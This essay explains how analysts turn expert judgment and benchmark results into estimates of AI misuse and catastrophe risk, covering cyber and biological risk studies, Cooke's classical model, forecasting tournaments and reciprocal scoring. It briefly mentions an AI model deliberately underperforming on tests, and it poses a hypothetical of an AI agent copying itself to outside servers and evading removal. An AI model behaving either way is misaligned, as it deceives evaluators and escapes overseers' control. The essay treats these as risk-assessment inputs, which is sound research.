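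In the fourth step, the analysts match each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI models. Experts then estimate what the factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The increase over the baseline is the uplift. Experts are told to assume that attackers can use all of the model's capabilities, so a developer with strong safeguards would also need an estimate of how often those safeguards hold. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the factors into a range of possible damages.

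An invented example shows why the team estimates each factor separately. Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. AI then attracts 20 more gangs, lets each gang make 30 attempts a year, and raises the success rate to 8% and the damage per successful attack to $250,000. The expected damage more than triples to $72 million a year, although no single factor doubles. Someone who guessed the total directly could easily have considered only the success rate.

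### How a benchmark result becomes a probability

SaferAI first tried expert elicitation on a single probability. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each listed with the fastest human team's solving time. In the paper's scenario, a criminal group has used targeted emails to get into a large company's systems and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

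The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five puzzles in order of difficulty. For each, they asked how likely the group would be to succeed if this was the hardest puzzle its AI model could solve. The experts worked in two separate groups and followed the IDEA protocol, so they estimated alone, discussed their answers and estimated again. The averages below come from the individual answers that the researchers published:

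| Hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A, before and after discussion | Group B, before and after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 30%, then 28% | 42%, then 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 43%, then 42% | 27%, then 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, then 39% | 30%, then 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 52%, then 58% | 34%, then 33% |
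| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, then 72% | 38%, then 38% |

The researchers fitted a curve through the combined answers. Once a tester knows how difficult a puzzle a new model can reliably solve, they can read the matching probability off the curve. The probability was 30–35% for the models of 2024 and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

That second range is wide mainly because the two groups disagreed about what the puzzles show. Group A thought many criminals have limited technical skill, so an AI model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles are tidier and more isolated than real malware development, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

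Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together. On the fourth puzzle, one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55%, towards colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. But the gap between the groups on that puzzle grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Each group had become more convinced of its own argument without hearing the other's. The organisers had split the panel because people contribute less in groups of more than five, but they could have kept the groups small and still had them swap written reasons before the second estimate.

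Discussion also seems to have corrected a mistake. One member of Group B lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30%, which explains most of the drop in that row. Other mistakes remained after the discussion, and the researchers had to exclude two experts who had misunderstood the question. The experts had only 15 minutes per puzzle, and several asked basic questions, such as what defences the company had and whether the AI model could solve the puzzle every time or just once. Only five people's answers cover all five puzzles, and Group B's last three averages come from two people.

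Even so, researchers can test whether skill at puzzles carries over to real attacks, which is where the two groups disagreed. They could give some people an AI model and compare their results with those of people without one.

### Two hundred numbers per round

In the full study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), experts had more time and covered a whole scenario. The researchers asked about ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals steal a company's data, encrypt its files and demand money. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The study also followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion.

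For each item, experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. For attempts per gang per year, an expert might give limits of 20 and 60, a best guess of 35, and 80% confidence. The analysts need the confidence figure to know how much probability to put outside the limits, because people mean different things by "plausible".

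The model had ten factors, and the experts considered each at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 items. Each item required four answers, so the experts gave 200 numbers per round, plus written reasons, over two rounds. According to the method paper, a single risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, the team did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

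Two odd answers suggest that the workload may have affected quality. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was only a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability, and may have believed that AI makes no difference to that factor or may have been tired. The organisers could have checked by repeating a few items in different words near the end, though this would have made the questionnaire even longer.

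The experts agreed far more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. A step that already succeeds 60% of the time can become at most 1.7 times as likely to succeed, but the number of attackers has no comparable limit, so one expert might expect it to double while another expects it to grow tenfold.

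The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. So some experts were confident even when they were far from the average. They may still be right, since the average may be wrong, but a narrow range from one panellist may not be comparable to a narrow range from another.

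The team's combined estimates of yearly damage were so skewed that the mean lay above the middle half of the results. A few very expensive outcomes therefore account for much of the expected loss, and a company that reported the median would give a much lower figure from the same data. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. Only the ransomware model uses estimates from a panel of people, while language models playing experts supplied the estimates for the other eight.

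### Errors in a three-step chain

Suppose an attacker has to get into a network, disable the backups and encrypt the files. If each step has a 50% chance of success once the step before it has worked, the whole attack succeeds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time. An expert whose estimates are ten percentage points too high at every step would put the figure at 0.6³, or 21.6%, and one whose estimates are ten points too low would put it at 0.4³, or 6.4%. These final figures differ more than threefold, even though ten points is a small error compared with the gap between the two groups in the pilot.

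More factors can make this better or worse. If ten factors are each 20% too high, their product is 1.2¹⁰, or about six times too high. If each is off by 20% in a random direction, many of the errors cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.8. Splitting a question into parts therefore works best when the errors are unrelated, which they probably aren't when the same people answer every part. Someone who overrates what puzzle-solving AI can do in the real world will probably overrate it at each step. After discussion, Group A's average was higher than Group B's on all five puzzles.

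The steps can also be related. Suppose each step of the attack works 80% of the time against the half of companies that are careless and 20% of the time against the half that are careful. The average for every step is still 50%, so an analyst who multiplies the averages gets 12.5%. But the attack succeeds 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time against careless companies and 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time against careful ones. The true average is therefore 26%, about twice what the analyst got by treating the steps as independent.

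This happens because attackers who get in are mostly inside careless companies. The second step then works 68% of the time, not 50%, and the third works 76% of the time. SaferAI's questions allow for this by asking for the probability of each step *given* that the previous one succeeded. This depends on experts making the adjustment. An expert who keeps picturing an average company will answer 50% each time, and no one will be able to detect the problem from the answer.

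When experts disagree, the result also depends on whether their answers are averaged before or after multiplying. If one expert says 80% for each of three steps and another says 20%, averaging their answers at each step and then multiplying gives 12.5%. Multiplying each expert's answers first and then averaging gives 26%. SaferAI's simulation takes the second approach, drawing all the factors in a run from a single expert. That keeps each expert's view of the attack coherent, but nearly all of the 26% comes from the expert who said 80%, so readers need to see each expert's result as well.

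The risk models still omit some connections between factors. If attacks succeed more often, more criminals will probably try them, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not link the two. The models also share a reliance on benchmark scores. If testers fail to get an AI model's best performance, or the AI model deliberately does badly, every factor that depends on the score will be too low. The team expects this uncertainty would outweigh every other one if analysts added it to the risk models.

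### What a list of steps leaves out

Murray and colleagues give three arguments for splitting a risk finely into smaller questions. Each question should be easier to answer, because an expert has fewer things to weigh at once. The answers also show which step holds attackers back, and the questions match benchmarks better, since most benchmarks test narrow skills. But they also explain how splitting a risk this way can reduce accuracy.

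A security specialist who estimates how often hackers get into a company draws on everything they have seen, including tricks that analysts would never list. If the analysts ask about named routes instead, any route they forgot is counted as impossible unless the model includes a "leak" term for unlisted causes. SaferAI set that term to zero for simplicity. Suppose there are three independent ways in, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A model that lists only two of them gives 19%.

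Whole scenarios can be missed in the same way, because the selection rules favour attacks that were common in the past. Some of the experts the team consulted suggested that AI could enable entirely new ones, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. The team replies that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That seems fair for ransomware, but it would be a poor assumption for catastrophes, because there are no past cases to select from.

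The method is also likely to understate rare, enormous losses. Experts give a range for the *average* damage per attack, not for how much damage varies between attacks. If 99 attacks cost $100,000 each and the hundredth costs $1 billion, the average is about $10 million, and an expert who pictures an ordinary attack will underestimate it by a factor of about 100. The team recommends modelling such extremes separately.

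The case for splitting the question rests more on these arguments and on practice in other industries than on a direct comparison. With little extra effort, a study could also ask each expert to estimate the total yearly damage directly, before they see what their separate answers imply. If an expert's direct estimate is ten times the product of their separate answers, either they have misjudged a part or the model has left something out, and asking them which would improve the study.

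Critics can also challenge each number in such a model separately, which they can't do with a single estimate such as a 10% chance of catastrophe. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts many more attacks per gang once AI can solve all the tasks in BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. Security companies should be able to detect an increase that large, but they would have trouble proving that AI caused it, because AI models and criminals' habits both keep changing.

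### Conditional forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological weapons, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, narrowed the question differently. Its 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters still estimated the chance of a disaster, in this case an epidemic in 2028 that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that kills more than 100,000. But they did so several times, each time assuming a specific fact about AI or policy.

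| What the experts assumed | Median annual risk |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows show that the experts expected the policy measures to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but the measures are demanding. Developers would have to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect those models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Companies that make DNA to order would have to check both their customers and the DNA they request.

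The experts also forecast when AI would reach each level of ability, and most expected this between 2030 and 2040. But when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the virology test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025. Most of the panel was wrong by at least five years, even though the question was narrow and clearly defined, with a measurable answer. Asking it that way did let everyone discover the error within months.

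Later evidence makes it doubtful that the annual risk was 1.5% from then on. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists after o3 had passed the test, and their median estimate of the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two panels were different, and some people in the second may not have known about o3. But experts who say that risk will rise fivefold if AI passes a test may be imagining AI that is also more capable in every other way. When a model passes the test without those other abilities, they may see little reason to raise their estimates.

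The second survey also asked people to predict the result of an experiment in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Over eight weeks, they used either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the experiment as the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with this type of work. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three main tasks. In fact, 6.6% and 5.2% did, or about five people and four. The trial found no sign that AI helped, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

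The experts had therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass a virology test, while the forecasters in the second survey overestimated how much AI would help a beginner in the lab. Converting test scores into risk requires a judgment about how the two are linked, and the hacking experts in SaferAI's pilot disagreed about that link. How much AI helps novices also depends on the type of work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI let people with little training match or beat experts at biology tasks done on a computer. A risk model with a single factor for how much AI helps novices would combine two very different numbers, which is a good reason to split that factor into lab work and computer work.

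65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's result and each other's predictions. Their estimates of the outbreak risk converged to a much narrower range, unlike those in the Persuasion Tournament, and the median dropped slightly, to 0.2%. The new evidence may explain why they converged, although seeing the other forecasts could also have contributed.

The forecasters also said that if a quarter of the novices with AI succeeded in a future trial, compared with 5% of those without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. A government could therefore fund that trial knowing beforehand how much the result should matter. Given what happened after o3 passed the virology test, it should still ask the forecasters again after the trial.

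## Can AI experts be tested on questions with known answers?

Most of the biology panel expected AI to pass the virology test years later than it did. An analyst who wants the same people to forecast another date could give more weight to those who came closest. Roger Cooke's classical model builds this kind of check into the elicitation by including seed questions, whose answers the analyst can verify, alongside the questions of interest.

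*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes analysts who want to know what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. In November 2019, they also ask experts about the share in 2015–2018, which the World Health Organization will publish in December. They can then score each expert's answers against the published figures.

### How the classical model scores an expert

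For each question, an expert gives the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true value should fall in the lowest interval 5% of the time, in each of the two middle ones 45% of the time, and in the highest 5% of the time. The analyst counts where the true values fell and compares the shares, *s*, with these expected shares, *p*:

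I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

Calibration score = 1 − F(2N · I(s, p))

N is the number of seeds, and F is the chi-square distribution function with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have results at least this far from the expected shares by bad luck. Suppose two experts answer ten seeds:

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Calibration score |
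| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected count | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.000005 |

For Expert A, I(s, p) is 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044. Multiplying by 2N, which is 20, gives 0.89, and the score is 0.83. For Expert B, I(s, p) is 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.45), or 1.36. Multiplying by 20 gives 27.3, and the score is about 0.000005. Expert A's score is the highest possible with ten seeds, because matching the expected proportions exactly would require splitting a true value between intervals.

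An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. The score for one question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the range of possible answers that each interval covers. If the answer is a percentage, an expert with quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, while one with 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The analyst averages these scores over all the seeds.

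An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, but is zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. Analysts often choose the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score. Suppose the information score is 0.55 for Expert A and 1.15 for both Expert B and a third expert, C. The true values fall 1, 6, 2 and 1 across C's four intervals, which gives C a calibration score of 0.39. Multiplying calibration by information gives 0.456 for A, 0.000006 for B and 0.452 for C. With a cut-off of 0.05, B gets no weight and A and C get about half each. C gets nearly as much weight as A, despite having less than half of A's calibration score, because C's ranges are half as wide.

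### What ten questions can establish

Ten seed questions are enough to expose severe overconfidence. Eight of the ten true values fell outside Expert B's ranges, which should have contained 90% of them. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in two million tests. Such tests are worth running because many experts fail them. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that less than a third of the experts in 33 applications of the model were statistically accurate.

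Ten seed questions are much less useful for telling a good expert from a mediocre one. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of missing at most two of the ten, and Expert A missed two. A perfectly calibrated expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more.

Small differences in the score can even be misleading. In an example from Hanea and Nane, two experts answer ten seeds identically, except that one expert's medians are exactly right on four. A true value that equals the median counts as falling below it, so the more accurate expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83. The chi-square formula is also a poor approximation with only ten seeds, so nobody should take B's 0.000005 literally. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good.

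One recommendation is to use at least 15 seed questions, which have known answers, in a workshop that lasts a day or more and has up to 35 real questions. *The forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, says it takes about 100 questions to separate consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. These figures are compatible because it is easier to find the worst experts on a panel than to rank the best. An AI assessor could manage 15 seed questions, but few busy specialists would answer 100.

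### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Analysts can rarely check whether the weights improved the answers, because they consulted experts about quantities nobody could observe. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore used the seeds, questions with known answers, both to set the weights and to test them. They analysed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds.

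Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one study when tested on the same seeds used to set them. This is weak evidence, because the weights had been fitted to those answers. An out-of-sample test is harder. With ten seeds, an analyst sets the weights using eight, scores the result on the other two, and repeats this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. In this test, performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result that strong would occur about one time in a thousand.

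But the combined score multiplies calibration by information, and performance weights scored higher only on information. In the out-of-sample tests, their information score was about twice that of equal weights, while their calibration score was about three-quarters as high. Colson and Cooke consider the loss in calibration small, because calibration scores within a single panel often differ by a factor of thousands. A narrower range helps someone planning an ordinary budget, but for a severe AI risk it could exclude the outcome that most needs preparation. An assessor should therefore look at the two scores separately before choosing the weights.

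Researchers have also disagreed about whether performance weights have an advantage and how large it is. Colson and Cooke recount that Robert Clemen first raised the out-of-sample question. He removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the rest. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended their analysis to 40.

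Cooke objects that removing one seed question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined probability of tails is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining data favour the first expert four to one, and the combined probability of tails falls to 32%. The analyst then tests this combination on the removed tail. The same thing happens in reverse with each head, so the method looks worse on every toss. The objection is sound and gives a reason to distrust that test, but it doesn't prove that performance weights work.

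Eggstaff and colleagues later tested every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in 45. On a comparable index, the combined score for performance weights was on average 2.25 times that for equal weights in those studies, but only 1.32 times in the 33 newer ones. Cooke, who invented the method, and Colson report that other teams' software gives different results from the standard program. An independent team would have to repeat the analysis before a regulator could treat the size of the advantage as settled.

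The average also includes failures, such as a study from San Diego in which performance weights did worse than equal weights no matter how the seed questions were split. Performance weighting helps more when at least one panel member is well calibrated. Its average advantage was 54% when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 14% when it was lower. An AI panel on which everyone is badly calibrated would therefore gain little from performance weighting.

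Analysts who have trouble finding seed questions may want to use very few. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* suggests that one or two could indicate whether weighting experts by performance will beat weighting them equally. Colson and Cooke advise caution, because experts' weights vary widely when they depend on so few answers.

### What could serve as AI seeds?

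The best seed questions are about outcomes in the experts' own field that will be known shortly after the elicitation. Questions about past facts are less useful because the experts may remember the answers, and past facts from a neighbouring field are a last resort. AI has plenty of measurements that will be published within months, although they become outdated quickly.

Seed questions about benchmark scores are the easiest to find. An analyst could ask what the best published score on a named test will be in three months. Some of these questions stop distinguishing between experts once models approach full marks, because everyone then gives much the same answer. The analyst also has to specify who runs the test and how hard they try to elicit the model's best performance. Experts who work for a developer may already have seen the result.

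Researchers also measure the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length isn't capped at 100%, as a benchmark score is, so it still separates experts after a benchmark no longer does. But each model provides only one such measurement, and later models tend to continue the trend of earlier ones.

Correlated seeds cause a problem for the scoring, which assumes that seeds are independent. Suppose an analyst uses ten measurements that all depend on how fast AI progresses this year. Even for a well-calibrated expert, there is a 5% chance that progress is faster than their 95% quantile allows. If the measurements move together perfectly, all ten true values then land in the top interval, and the expert's calibration score is less than one in a trillion. The model would discard a good expert because of a single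 surprise. An expert who happened to guess the year's pace correctly would look excellent on all ten.

Uplift trials test how what a model can do relates to how much it helps someone, which matters more to a risk estimate. Each trial could provide several seed questions, such as what share of novices finish each task with and without AI. These questions can be very informative. In the laboratory trial, for example, AI gave novices no visible help, contrary to the median forecast. But such trials are slow and expensive, and the answers within one trial are correlated.

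Incident counts come closest to measuring actual harm. An analyst could ask how many AI-assisted fraud cases a public database will record next quarter. But the count depends on reporting as well as harm. A new law requiring companies to disclose incidents could double the count even if fraud did not increase, and an expert who foresaw the law would outscore one who understood fraud but did not expect the law.

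A mixture of all four would be better than ten benchmark scores, since no single surprise would decide the result. It would also show which subjects an expert knows well. If someone predicts test scores well but incidents badly, the analyst should not use a single weight for both.

Question format is a more serious obstacle for estimates of catastrophe. Hanea and Nane argue that seeds should have exactly the same format as the real questions, because skill at one kind of judgment may not transfer to another. A couple of studies even found that experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Nearly all applications of the classical model use quantiles. Cooke proposed a version for the probabilities of events, but it needs many more seeds, and the standard software does not include it. Analysts also shouldn't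 mix quantile questions with event-probability questions.

An assessor could therefore use the standard model for parameters in a risk model, such as the number of attacks per gang. The assessor could also use it for capability dates if the experts think the capability will almost certainly arrive, because an expert who gives it a 20% chance of never arriving has no 95% quantile to report. The standard model does not cover the probability of a catastrophe. Scores on benchmark seeds would be the wrong basis for weighting experts' answers to that question, however high the scores were.

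### How forecasters did on AI questions

The most useful public record of AI forecasts by named groups comes from the 2022 Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, including four on AI performance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
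| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. How much this favours the experts depends on whether the four outcomes count as separate evidence. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give the experts' forecasts about 65 times as much support as the superforecasters'. But the same improvement in language models probably largely explains all four outcomes. If they amount to one surprise, the ratio is between two and four, a modest advantage that an analyst could easily overstate by treating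 the questions as independent.

The experts may also have been right partly because specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own technology. In the same tournament, domain experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. These specialists were different people from the AI experts, but the pattern is a reason not to treat the AI result as proof of special insight.

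Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat the rule that extends the trend.

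An AI risk assessor can use this result by adding the trend line to the panel as an extra "expert". The assessor would calculate its 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles from past data and score them on the same seed questions. If the human experts don't score better than the trend line on questions about capability dates, the assessor should start from the trend and ask the experts only why it might change.

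### From short-term skill to rare catastrophes

If accurate short-term forecasters also judged catastrophes better, a regulator could follow the estimates of those with the best records. To see what that would mean in practice, researchers ranked the tournament's participants by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the rankings with their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI. The correlations were all close to zero and not statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give systematically higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter.

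So a regulator who kept only the best short-term forecasters would have no reason to expect different risk estimates. Nobody knows which long-term estimates are right, so the finding doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for judging catastrophes. The measure of accuracy is also noisy. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people and 38 questions, most of which had nothing to do with AI. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would appear as 0.1, which a study of that size could easily miss.

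Even a thousand seed questions about AI benchmarks would test only part of an expert's estimate of catastrophe. The estimate combines a judgment about whether dangerous AI will arrive with a judgment about what happens if it does, and benchmark questions can test only the first. Suppose two experts with superb records on benchmark forecasts both give a 50% chance that AI will surpass people at most work by 2040. One gives a 50% chance of catastrophe if that happens, and the other gives 0.2%. Ignoring other routes to catastrophe, their overall estimates are 25% and 0.1%, and the difference comes entirely from the second judgment.

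Seed questions about uplift and incidents would test a little of the second half. Someone who repeatedly overestimates how much AI helps novices in a laboratory has probably misjudged something that also matters for a deliberate epidemic. But the most contested part is how very capable systems will behave and whether people can stop them, and current systems provide few measurable answers to that. Seed questions can therefore justify giving someone less weight on a particular step in a risk model, but a regulator can't use them to decide between estimates of 25% and 0.1%.

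### Conditional questions and early indicators

Because catastrophe forecasts can't be scored in time, researchers look for earlier events that should change those forecasts. In the adversarial collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters, participants searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would shift their estimates the most. Analysts can arrange such questions in a conditional tree, in which each branch assumes that an earlier event did or did not happen. Each expert gives the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe on each branch.

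The overall estimate has to agree with the branches. Suppose the event is that an AI agent copies itself to outside servers and evades removal for a month before 2030:

| | Chance of the event | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned expert | 50% | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.12% |

The tree is a good check for consistency. The concerned expert's 20% is 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 5%, so an expert who gave the same branches but a direct estimate of 2% would have to change one or the other. In 2030, the analyst can also score the forecasts of the event itself. If it happens, the gap between the experts should fall from about 170-fold to 35-fold. If it doesn't, the gap should grow to 250-fold. Neither outcome will show whose branch probabilities were right, because both experts will have revised their views as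 they said they would.

Trees also grow quickly, since five yes-or-no events produce 32 combinations, each needing its own probability of catastrophe. Experts who were already tired after giving 200 numbers per round would struggle to estimate many of these, so an analyst should choose one or two events that matter a lot.

An early indicator is useful only if the experts have imagined it correctly. After AI passed the virology test, a second panel's estimate of epidemic risk did not show the rise that the first panel had predicted. To find out whether experts change their estimates as they said they would, analysts have to record each person's prediction beforehand and ask the same people again afterwards.

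The indicator also needs a reliable way to resolve. One tournament question asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The question will have a clear answer, but a forecaster could lose points because Bostrom uses a stricter definition of general intelligence than they do.

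Conditional questions are especially risky when the condition is a policy. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with COVID-19 mask mandates. A mandate may reduce deaths, but governments are also more likely to impose one when many people are dying.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a severe wave and a mild wave are equally likely. Without a mask mandate, the severe wave would kill 300,000 people and the mild one 100,000, and a mandate would cut either figure by a tenth. The forecaster expects a mandate in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. The expected deaths are 234,000 if there is a mandate and 140,000 if there isn't. A careless reader would conclude that mandates increase deaths, although the forecaster believes they reduce them.

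Asking about AI risk "if governments require licences for large models" has the same flaw, because governments are more likely to require them after a frightening incident. Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and that everything else stays the same in the short run. This isolates the effect the forecaster thinks the policy has. However, nobody can score the answer, because we never observe what would have happened if the government had acted differently.

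### Rewards for predicting another panel

Reciprocal scoring is meant for questions that can't be scored against a known answer. The organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two separate groups, and each person predicts the other group's median answer. Closer predictions earn bigger prizes. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully and report honestly, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

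People could also win by agreeing on an answer that takes little or no work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, the others must do it too if they want to match. This assumes that people who do the modelling expect each other to reach the same answer.

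The evidence that scoring people against a panel's forecasts works comes mainly from a randomised experiment in June 2021. Researchers asked 1,284 people for quantiles on ten questions about things like COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of that month. They told one group they would reward closeness to the true outcome, told a second they would reward closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and gave a third no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the typical person in the second group was as accurate as in the first, and both did better than the third. On a measure that used all the quantiles, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

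This shows that people will put effort into predicting a panel's answers. But the superforecasters on that panel were competing for prizes based on the true outcomes, so they had a reason to be accurate. In a question about AI catastrophe, both panels would be predicting each other, and neither would ever be scored against an outcome. The experiment's questions also resolved within a month, and forecasters had plenty of relevant data.

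In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters used the method to estimate how 13 policies or bundles of policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams converged, and the researchers say the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight. Estimating the effects of policies is closer to what governments need, but the teams' agreement is weak evidence that the method works, because the method pays people to agree.

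The assumption that careful people reach the same answer fails for AI catastrophe, as the tournament and the adversarial collaboration showed. Suppose a panel has six sceptics at 0.1% and five concerned experts at 25%, so its median is 0.1%. Replacing one sceptic with a concerned expert would raise the median to 25%. A forecaster on the other panel would therefore earn more by finding out who had been invited than by thinking about AI. Forecasters may also be tempted to repeat published estimates. If everyone has read that the median expert says 2%, two panels whose members privately believe 10% can both report 2% and collect the full prize.

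The method can also discourage people from using what they know. A forecaster who has seen an obscure but important report gains nothing from using it if the other group has not seen it. Karger and colleagues propose larger teams, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Larger teams won't help when the information is a developer's confidential test result, which outsiders cannot find.

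Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend such measures as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, but say the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years. Over that period, an AI assessor could use reciprocal scoring to estimate how much a specific safeguard would reduce successful attacks. The assessor would give both panels the same evidence and could also reward them for accurate answers to related questions whose outcomes become known, such as the results of a planned trial. For the probability of catastrophe, it would be safer to pay experts for explaining their reasoning clearly and to publish their answers separately, because rewarding them for matching other people could hide disagreement that a government needs to see.

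## Who should serve when the best-informed experts work for developers?

A developer's staff have evidence that even a very large panel of outsiders cannot get, such as confidential test results. They can use models months before release, and they see failed experiments and records of how customers try to misuse a product. An analyst who leaves them out loses this evidence. But they depend on the company for a salary and many own shares in it, which may bias their answers, and some have signed agreements that stop them from telling a panel what they know.

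### Which way the bias runs

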